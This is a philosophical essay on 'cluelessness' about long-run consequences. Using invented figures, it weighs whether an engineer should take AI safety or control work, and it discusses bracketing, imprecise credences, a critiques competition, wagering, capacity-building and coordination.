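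The calculation cannot establish that control research might be bad in expectation, because its input ranges already included that possibility. The conclusion depends on the reasons for the unfavourable ends of those ranges. The research might speed up AI development, make companies complacent, or attract people who would have reduced the risk more effectively in another way. All of these could happen, but that is a weaker claim than saying that a reasonable estimate of the *average* result could be negative. Greaves and MacAskill would deny only the stronger claim.

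The usual defence of taking a safety job at an AI company is that these companies already employ many people to make their systems more capable, so one safety researcher speeds up that work only a little and may make the systems much safer. But someone else might have done the safety work too. 80,000 Hours has partly accepted the charge that such jobs do harm. In its career review of work at leading AI companies, it advised that many roles could help prevent a catastrophe, that some risk doing substantial harm, and that people should probably avoid certain roles altogether. This advice is sensible for someone who can tell which roles to avoid, but a person who shares DiGiovanni's doubts will have them about each role.

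Diversifying, for example by keeping a well-paid job and dividing donations among several causes, doesn't solve the engineer's problem either. It handles risk well if each cause is at least slightly good in expectation. But if the engineer has no idea whether safety work is good or bad, they have no more reason to give it a tenth of their money than to give that tenth to its opponents.

These arguments have affected at least one person's career. A commenter in the forum discussion *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* (2026), who works on animal welfare, reported that they would have been significantly more likely to work on AI safety if they had not read DiGiovanni's sequence. The change was small, because they were already thinking about animal welfare and the AI work they had considered aimed to prevent extreme suffering in the future.

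### Preventing extinction when the future might be terrible

Suppose the engineer's work really does make human extinction less likely. It could still do harm if the surviving civilisation took factory farming to other planets or ran vast numbers of suffering digital minds. Let *p* be the probability that the surviving future is good, with a value of 1, and let a bad future have a value of −*k*. If extinction has a value of 0, survival is worth

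*p* − (1 − *p*)*k*.

With *p* = 0.9, this is negative whenever *k* is greater than 9, so someone who is 90% sure of a good future should still oppose survival if a bad future would be more than nine times as bad as a good one would be good. People who give special weight to suffering may well think it would be, while those who weigh happiness and suffering equally have less reason to think so, and for them a 90% chance of a good future is a strong argument for survival.

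The engineer's case is further complicated because misaligned AI systems that kill everyone may then settle space, so the alternative to a human future may be an AI future rather than an empty one. DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear whether the human or the AI future would be better, because that depends on how human values would develop, which humans would be in charge, and what goals the AI systems would have. Most people's confidence that a human future is better may come partly from picturing humans who share their values.

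Defenders of AI safety work sometimes reply that nobody needs to estimate every effect. They argue that extinction would be such a large and permanent change that it should outweigh the other effects, so we only need to know that preventing it is good and that our work makes it less likely.

DiGiovanni argues that AI safety work lacks two kinds of robustness. An intervention has *outcome robustness* if changing its target, such as the risk of extinction, in the intended direction would be good. It has *implementation robustness* if it does change the target in that direction and has no side effects that could outweigh the benefit. In *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*, he adds that the interventions proposed against extinction do not seem to reliably reduce the risk, and that even if they did, their effects on animal suffering might outweigh the benefit.

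The defenders are right that one large enough effect can settle a comparison without a complete list of the others. For example, we could know that diverting an asteroid from Earth does more good than harm without studying its effects on traffic. But the engineer's work would affect the risk of extinction much less directly than a rocket would affect an asteroid, and it might cause a catastrophe rather than prevent one.

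### Is it arbitrary to choose a number?

Arepo, a forum user, doubted that there is a problem to solve. Commenting on Tremlett and Aldred's announcement, Arepo argued that every belief ultimately rests on something that has no further justification, and that credences about the far future are no worse in this respect than credences about rain. Arepo also argued that expected value works well for short-term decisions, that there is no principled difference between the short term and the long term, and that effects we know nothing about should count as zero.

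DiGiovanni replied that assigning a precise credence here means picking one number over many others for no reason. He also thinks the engineer's decision differs in principle from everyday ones, because filling in the details of a coarse model in another, equally arbitrary way can change which option looks better. A rain forecast can be a little off without affecting whether to take an umbrella, but a small change in the engineer's estimates can reverse the decision.

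This answers Arepo well but also creates a difficulty for DiGiovanni. He accepts that the ends of his ranges are arbitrary too, and calls his model the least bad way to represent a vague state of mind. But the verdict can depend entirely on where the lower end falls, as it did for the two ranges in the previous section.

In *AMA*, someone posting on behalf of the AI model Claude asked whether the representor includes every probability function that the evidence fails to rule out, or only those that we have some positive reason to take seriously. DiGiovanni replied that neither description is quite right. He would start as someone with precise credences does and, whenever the choice among several functions seemed arbitrary, include them all. He added that we can have general grounds for thinking that undiscovered considerations favour one side, such as bias in which ideas occur to us, even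 if we can't name any of them. That seems right, but from such grounds we can conclude only that the range should be wider, and the engineer needs to know how much wider.

Gregory Lewis would keep a precise credence and attribute the discomfort to how easily that credence could change. He would treat cluelessness as a reason to investigate when the stakes are high and the answer can be found. When it is time to decide, he would have the engineer act on the credence they then hold.

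Lewis prefers this approach mainly because he thinks people like us make better decisions with precise estimates than with imprecise ones. He points out that forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, and infers that the same sort of thinking should do at least slightly better than chance at choosing between good causes. DiGiovanni objects that we have no direct evidence that our intuitions about the overall good tend to be right, and that they may systematically follow something other than the truth. The forecasting record supports Lewis on questions that have an answer within a few years, such as whether a company will adopt a new safety method, but nobody has scored a forecast of an action's total effect on the future.

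### The Cluelessness Critiques Competition

Entrants to the competition had until 14 August 2026 to challenge a premise or the inference from the premises to the conclusion, or to accept the argument and propose what an altruist should do anyway. The grant-maker Macroscopic Ventures offered prizes of $2,500, $1,500 and $1,000 for the three best essays, and up to $50,000 for an original solution or a critique that gave an impartial altruist real grounds for rejecting DiGiovanni's conclusion. The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, who has written with DiGiovanni on the subject. Anon324, a forum user, thought it strange that DiGiovanni and a co-author were judging critiques of DiGiovanni's argument.

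The Cluelessness Critiques Competition received 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*). Elliott Thornley won first prize. Magnus Vinding and an author using the name Impartial Partially shared second place and received $1,500 each. Impartial Partially's essay defended a form of bracketing, which means deciding by the consequences one is not clueless about. The judges said that the essays had not significantly changed their minds, and they did not award the large prize, which remains open. Given who the judges were, this is weak evidence that the cluelessness argument is sound.

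Thornley's essay contains the clearest challenge to the inference. Suppose you are so clueless about some proposition that your representor includes one function on which its probability is below 1% and another on which it is above 99%. You can save 100 lives if the proposition is true, save 100 lives if it is false, or save one life for certain. Neither gamble is better than the certain option on every function. But you could also toss a fair coin to decide which gamble to take. If the proposition has probability *p*, the expected number of lives saved is

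½ × 100*p* + ½ × 100(1 − *p*) = 50.

The coin toss beats the certain option on every function in the representor, so you have a reason to prefer the toss even by DiGiovanni's standard. More generally, under fairly standard assumptions, if an option is not best on any of the functions, some random mixture of the alternatives beats it on all of them.

Real options of this kind are harder to find. Thornley suggested a donation of exactly $5 to Make-A-Wish, because reflection would never show that it was better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A commenter pointed out that this does not make it *worse* than either. Thornley conceded that the test fails, but this does not affect the mathematical result.

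Thornley proposes choosing an option that is better than all the others on at least one function. Clifton found the argument "really neat" but thought that being best on one function is very weak support. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function and terrible on another, on which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause in AI development. The engineer faces nearly the same choice, and Thornley's rule permits both options.

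Vinding's essay criticizes the maximality rule, under which a single function can block a preference that all the others support. Vinding would let preferences come in degrees. One proposed measure divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' expected-value ranges by the sum of their half-widths. A score above 1 means that the ranges do not overlap. The project from the previous section had an expected value between −0.2 and +0.4, so its midpoint is 0.1 and its half-width is 0.3. Compared with doing nothing, which is worth 0, it scores about 0.33. This is a weak preference for the project, whereas the maximality rule gives none.

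Mogensen was unsure how to understand a graded answer to the yes-or-no question of whether to prefer one act to another. Clifton thought that the edges of our representors are too fuzzy for us to calculate Vinding's score, and DiGiovanni has made a similar complaint about degrees of justification in general. Their objection has force, since the midpoint depends on both ends of the range. But fuzzy edges are just as much of a problem for the maximality rule. Moving the lower end slightly changes Vinding's score only slightly, but it can reverse the rule's verdict.

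In the shortlisted essay *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, West suggests that people often have the relevant facts but have not worked out what follows from them, so a new argument is like the result of a calculation they had not finished. In another shortlisted essay, *A case for ignoring unawareness*, Toby Crisford considers the pragmatic response that if the argument leaves us no good reason to choose anything, we may as well assume it is wrong. He grants that DiGiovanni has a convincing reply, that we would still have other moral reasons to act on.

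Jim Buhler, in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, tests the claim that our understanding is too coarse to compare *any* two actions. Buhler begins with an idealised choice involving a button and a certain catastrophe, where a preference is clearly justified, and then gradually adds uncertainty and possible side effects to find the point at which the preference becomes arbitrary and check whether every real decision lies beyond it. If a preference between even one real pair of actions were justified, DiGiovanni's conclusion as he states it would be false, although a preference between the engineer's two options might still be arbitrary.

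## What can guide the choice if nobody knows?

If the engineer cannot tell whether safety work does more good than harm, the maximality rule permits them either to take a safety job or to turn it down, so it doesn't help them decide. Justifying the job requires a reason to prefer it to the alternatives.

Suppose the engineer now has two offers from the same AI company. The fraud team stops criminals from using the company's current systems to cheat people. The control team develops ways to restrain future systems that may have bad goals. The figures below for these jobs are invented.

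### Bracketing

When we compare bed nets with Make-A-Wish, many of us want to ignore any effects on population growth and extinction and just weigh a saved life against a granted wish. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues turn this intuition into a theory of choice in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025).

They divide an action's consequences among beneficiaries, who may be people or, less naturally, regions of space and time. Let uᵢ(w) be the value for beneficiary i if the world turns out as w. For a group S of beneficiaries and a probability function P, the expected value of action a is

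V(a) = Σ P(w | a) U(w),

where the sum runs over all the ways w that the world might turn out, and U(w) is the total of uᵢ(w) for the members of S. A group is a *bracket-set* for two actions if one of them is at least as good for the group as the other on every function in the representor. A bracket-set is *maximal* if no larger bracket-set contains it. On top-down bracketing, the version that Kollin and colleagues prefer, a ranks above b if a is at least as good as b for every maximal bracket-set and better for at least one.

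Suppose the fraud team is better than the control team by 3 units for people now alive, on every function. For future people, the difference could be anywhere from −90 to +90. The total difference then lies between −87 and +93, so an ordinary consequentialist with this representor cannot rank the jobs. But people now alive form a bracket-set, and adding future people would make the comparison indeterminate, so the engineer should join the fraud team.

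The future people fall into two groups, those who would gain if the engineer joined the fraud team and those who would lose. The gain and the loss each lie between 10 and 100 units, and the representor includes every combination.

| Group | Fraud team minus control team | Better job for the group |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | +3 | fraud team |
| Alive + future gainers | +13 to +103 | fraud team |
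| Alive + future losers | −97 to −7 | control team |
| Future gainers + future losers | −90 to +90 | indeterminate |
| Everyone | −87 to +93 | indeterminate |

There are now two maximal bracket-sets, and they rank the jobs differently, so top-down bracketing no longer gives an overall ranking. The only change is in how we group the jobs' consequences.

The second grouping isn't far-fetched, because our choices affect who will be born. DiGiovanni makes the same point about donating to buy bed nets. Some moments of people's lives in the far future would occur only if the donation backfired, and others only if it did good, so we can build one maximal bracket-set in favour of the donation and another against it. Grouping effects by region of space and time avoids this problem. A distant region might contain happy or miserable people whichever job the engineer takes, so we can set it aside. But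 we help people for their own sake, and it is hard to see why our reasons should depend on how we divide up the places and times in which they live.

Impartial Partially (2026), in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, defends a simpler version, in which we set aside each individual for whom the comparison is indeterminate and add up the effects on the rest. Kollin and colleagues reject this version because of cases like the following, in which we know nothing about a coin's bias. Option A gives Ann 1 unit, and also gives 10 units to Bob if the coin lands heads or to Carol if it lands tails. Option B gives Ann nothing, but gives 20 units to Carol on heads or to Bob on tails. B produces 20 units however the coin lands, and A produces only 11. Yet we can't say which option is better for Bob or for Carol, so we set them both aside and favor A because it is better for Ann.

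*Impartial Partially* defends this view by arguing that altruistic reasons come from individual people, and Ann is the only one with a definite complaint. The view still has a serious drawback, since we know for certain that B does more good. According to *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, one judge moved towards the bottom-up version after reading the essay, but was pessimistic about whether the best-motivated forms of bracketing would guide action at all.

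Both versions can also rank three options in a circle, because we may set aside different beneficiaries for each pair. Someone who traded step by step according to such a ranking could end up with something strictly worse than they started with. Kollin and colleagues prevent this by first discarding plans that ordinary consequentialism rules out, then applying bracketing to the rest. They admit that the resulting theory may not always recommend gathering information when it should.

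Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours work with near-term benefits. This doesn't rule out the control team, since an AI catastrophe could kill people who are alive today. But the engineer would have to show that joining lowers the risk of those deaths on every function in the representor, and the worry about speeding up the employer applies to the next ten years as much as to the next thousand. DiGiovanni also doubts that a reason to save a life should weigh as much when it depends on bracketing as when saving the life is best overall. He is less doubtful in some personal cases, such as when he imagines sparing a loved one needless pain in the near future and the bracketed reason feels weighty to him.

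### Wagering that one is not clueless

The engineer could adopt the pragmatic response that Crisford considers and follow their best guess, on the grounds that they lose nothing by doing so if the sceptical argument is right. If that guess favours the control team, they should join it.

DiGiovanni rejects this wager because being clueless about two jobs is different from knowing that they are equally good. Suppose the engineer has a credence of 0.1 that their best guess is reliable, and that the control team is better by 10 units if it is. If the jobs are equally good when the guess is unreliable, the control team is better by 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit in expectation, and the wager succeeds. But if the difference in that case is anywhere between −10 and +10, the overall expected difference runs from 1 − (0.9 × 10) = −8 to 1 + (0.9 × 10) = +10. The wager adds only 1 unit to each end of this range,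 which still includes zero, so it doesn't settle which job is better.

Wagering is easier if preference comes in degrees. Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, proposes wagering on whichever option scores best on a graded measure. On the measure described in the previous section, the range from −8 to +10 has a midpoint of 1 and a half-width of 9, so the control team scores about 0.11. This gives the engineer a reason to join, though a very weak one. DiGiovanni replies that, once he accounts for everything he is unaware of, he sees no grounds for thinking that the upper end of such a range is further from zero than the lower end. In the example, the midpoint is 1 rather than 0 because of the engineer's 0.1 credence in their own best guess, so they need some basis for that credence before the wager can justify joining.

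Someone might still join the control team because nobody has suggested anything better. DiGiovanni thinks people who do this should admit that this is their reason, because they will then be more willing to change course if someone suggests a better idea.

### Gathering evidence first

The engineer could also gather evidence before choosing. Some questions about the far future may be impossible to answer through research, so the value of waiting depends on how likely an answer is.

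Suppose the control job is worth +10 if it helps and −10 if it backfires, and the probability *p* that it helps lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The job's expected value is 20*p* − 10, which lies between −4 and +4, so the maximality rule gives no reason to prefer it to doing nothing. Now suppose a year of research has a probability *r* of revealing which outcome would occur.

- An engineer who is inclined to accept could do the research and then accept unless it shows that the job would backfire. This adds 10*r*(1 − *p*), which is at least 3*r* on every function.
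- An engineer who is inclined to refuse could do the research and then refuse unless it shows that the job would help. This adds 10*rp*, which is also at least 3*r*.

Research is therefore worth including in either plan, even under the maximality rule, as long as its total downside is less than 3*r* units. But *r* may be tiny for questions about effects centuries away. If *r* = 0.01, the total downside must be less than 0.03 units, including any harm from the delay or the research itself.

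*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* makes the case for optimism about learning, treating it as absurd that someone could have no more reason to learn about their options than to do something random. Its author concedes that gaining knowledge takes resources and that, when credences are imprecise, new information can widen their range. For example, suppose you know a coin is fair but have no idea whether some proposition H is true. A reliable friend tells you that the coin landed heads if and only if H is true. Your credence in heads then goes from exactly 0.5 to being as imprecise as your credence in H.

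DiGiovanni adds that even private study can backfire. Someone who spends their free time looking for robust interventions, instead of reflecting on virtue ethics, might later attempt something worse as a result. The essay replies that this could happen with any kind of learning, and that nobody has shown why it should be a severe problem for impartial altruists. It may be severe for them because the stakes are so large that a minute effect on the risk of extinction could amount to many times 0.03 units. Still, the engineer has a stronger case for studying questions that have answers, such as whether safety teams delay the release of dangerous systems, than for trying to work out the total effect of a career. They could ask for a six-month contract and use it to find out whether the team causes such delays.

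### Building capacity for later

Someone who can't find the answer now can prepare for a time when they, or people who share their aims, know more. They might save money, learn skills that are useful for many purposes, or help to build research institutes. This approach, often called capacity-building, is attractive because it is flexible. Savings can pay for control research if it turns out to help, or for a campaign against it if it doesn't. Vinding suggests that research and flexible resources may do well on a graded measure. Much of their value, Vinding argues, is that they let people act on considerations nobody has thought of yet, which would make unawareness a reason to build capacity.

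DiGiovanni replies that any concrete way of building capacity has its own unintended effects, which we understand just as coarsely. For instance, an institute that trains safety researchers also trains people whom AI companies can hire to make their systems more powerful. If such effects influence whose values become permanent, they may well outweigh the intended benefit. Knowing more later doesn't help if the damage is irreversible by then.

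This objection is stronger against institutes than against savings. Saving money doesn't reveal secrets or recruit anyone, although someone who saves may miss an opportunity that exists only now. The less a strategy changes the world in the meantime, the smaller the side effects DiGiovanni can point to, but he would still ask why we should expect the benefit to outweigh them.

Even if capacity-building works as a guide, it favours whichever job offers the best training, pay and freedom to leave. That might be a job on the control team, but it might also be one at a bank, in which case the engineer would have no reason to prefer safety work until they had learned more.

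### Acting together with people who disagree

Two people with opposite views can sometimes find a plan that is better on both views. In the first section's example, the safety job was worth 10 on the hopeful function and −10 on the gloomy one, the campaign against the company had the reverse values, and staying put and donating was worth 1 on both. If a hopeful engineer takes the job and a gloomy friend campaigns, their efforts add up to 0 on either function. If both stay put and donate, the total is 2 on either. They therefore have a reason to strike a deal, even though they still disagree about AI safety.

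A portfolio of careers can also justify the safety job. Suppose each project gains 10 units when the view behind it is right and loses 4 when that view is wrong.

| Joint plan | Hopeful function | Gloomy function |
|---|---|---|
| One takes the safety job, one campaigns | 10 − 4 = 6 | −4 + 10 = 6 |
| Both stay put and donate | 2 | 2 |

The mixed portfolio is now better on both functions, even though each project on its own might do harm. This differs from spreading donations among causes of unknown value, because here each project does well exactly when the other does badly. The idea is the same as tossing a coin between Thornley's two gambles, with two people in place of the coin.

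However, the pair must decide together. If the friend will campaign whatever the engineer does, the engineer's own choice is again between a job worth 10 or −4 and donations worth 1, and the maximality rule permits either. Members of a large movement rarely make binding agreements about one another's careers. They would also need to know that the possible gains exceed the possible losses. Anyone persuaded by DiGiovanni will doubt that, and will also doubt that donations are certain to do good.

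### Choosing on other grounds

The philosopher Anders Herlitz has studied how to make a justified choice when the main standard doesn't fully rank the options. In a two-step method, you first discard any option that is worse than another by the main standard, then use a second standard to choose among the rest. Kollin and colleagues consider this approach for bottom-up bracketing. It would give the right answer in the case of Ann, Bob and Carol, where B is better overall. But if we add a fourth person whose prospects make the overall comparison indeterminate, the second step again sets Bob and Carol aside and selects A.

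The engineer could use a different second standard, such as how much time each option leaves for an ageing parent. Suppose joining the control team full-time is worth 10 on one function and −10 on the other, joining part-time is worth 8 and −11, and staying put is worth 1 on both. Part-time work leaves the most time for the parent and full-time work the least. The first step removes the part-time job, because the full-time one is better on both functions, and the second step then favours staying put. If the company withdraws the full-time offer, the first step no longer removes the part-time job, and the second step favours it. The engineer would then join the control team because they had lost an offer they would have refused. This is awkward, but it doesn't seem to be a decisive objection, since the part-time job really is a worse way to do safety work when a full-time one is available.

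The second standard could also be a moral one, such as honesty or compassion, which DiGiovanni's argument does not undermine. The engineer might refuse a post that required them to mislead the public about risks, or join the fraud team out of concern for victims of fraud. Kollin and colleagues suggest that bracketing could also be applied to moral theories instead of beneficiaries. An engineer torn between impartial consequentialism and everyday morality could then set aside the theory that gives no verdict and follow the other.

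But it may be impossible to keep consequences out of everyday morality. Tremlett and Aldred, answering questions about the competition, passed on a judge's remark that any plausible moral view needs some limited form of consequentialism. For example, if we can save either one drowning child or two, we should save two. We then need to explain why the number of children matters while the unknown effects of their later lives do not. Even concern for our own families raises the problem. DiGiovanni thinks he is plausibly clueless about how his actions affect his loved ones over their whole lives.

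These other reasons also seem better at ruling jobs out than at favouring safety work. DiGiovanni thinks that unless the impartial good favours trying to prevent AI misalignment, it doesn't look clearly preferable to studying a branch of philosophy with no altruistic value. That may be too strong for someone who already builds AI systems. People who create a danger usually have a duty to take reasonable care to protect those they expose to it, and we don't normally expect them to calculate the effects over the next thousand years first. This duty could give such an engineer a reason to move to a safety team, but it wouldn't apply to an outsider choosing a first job.
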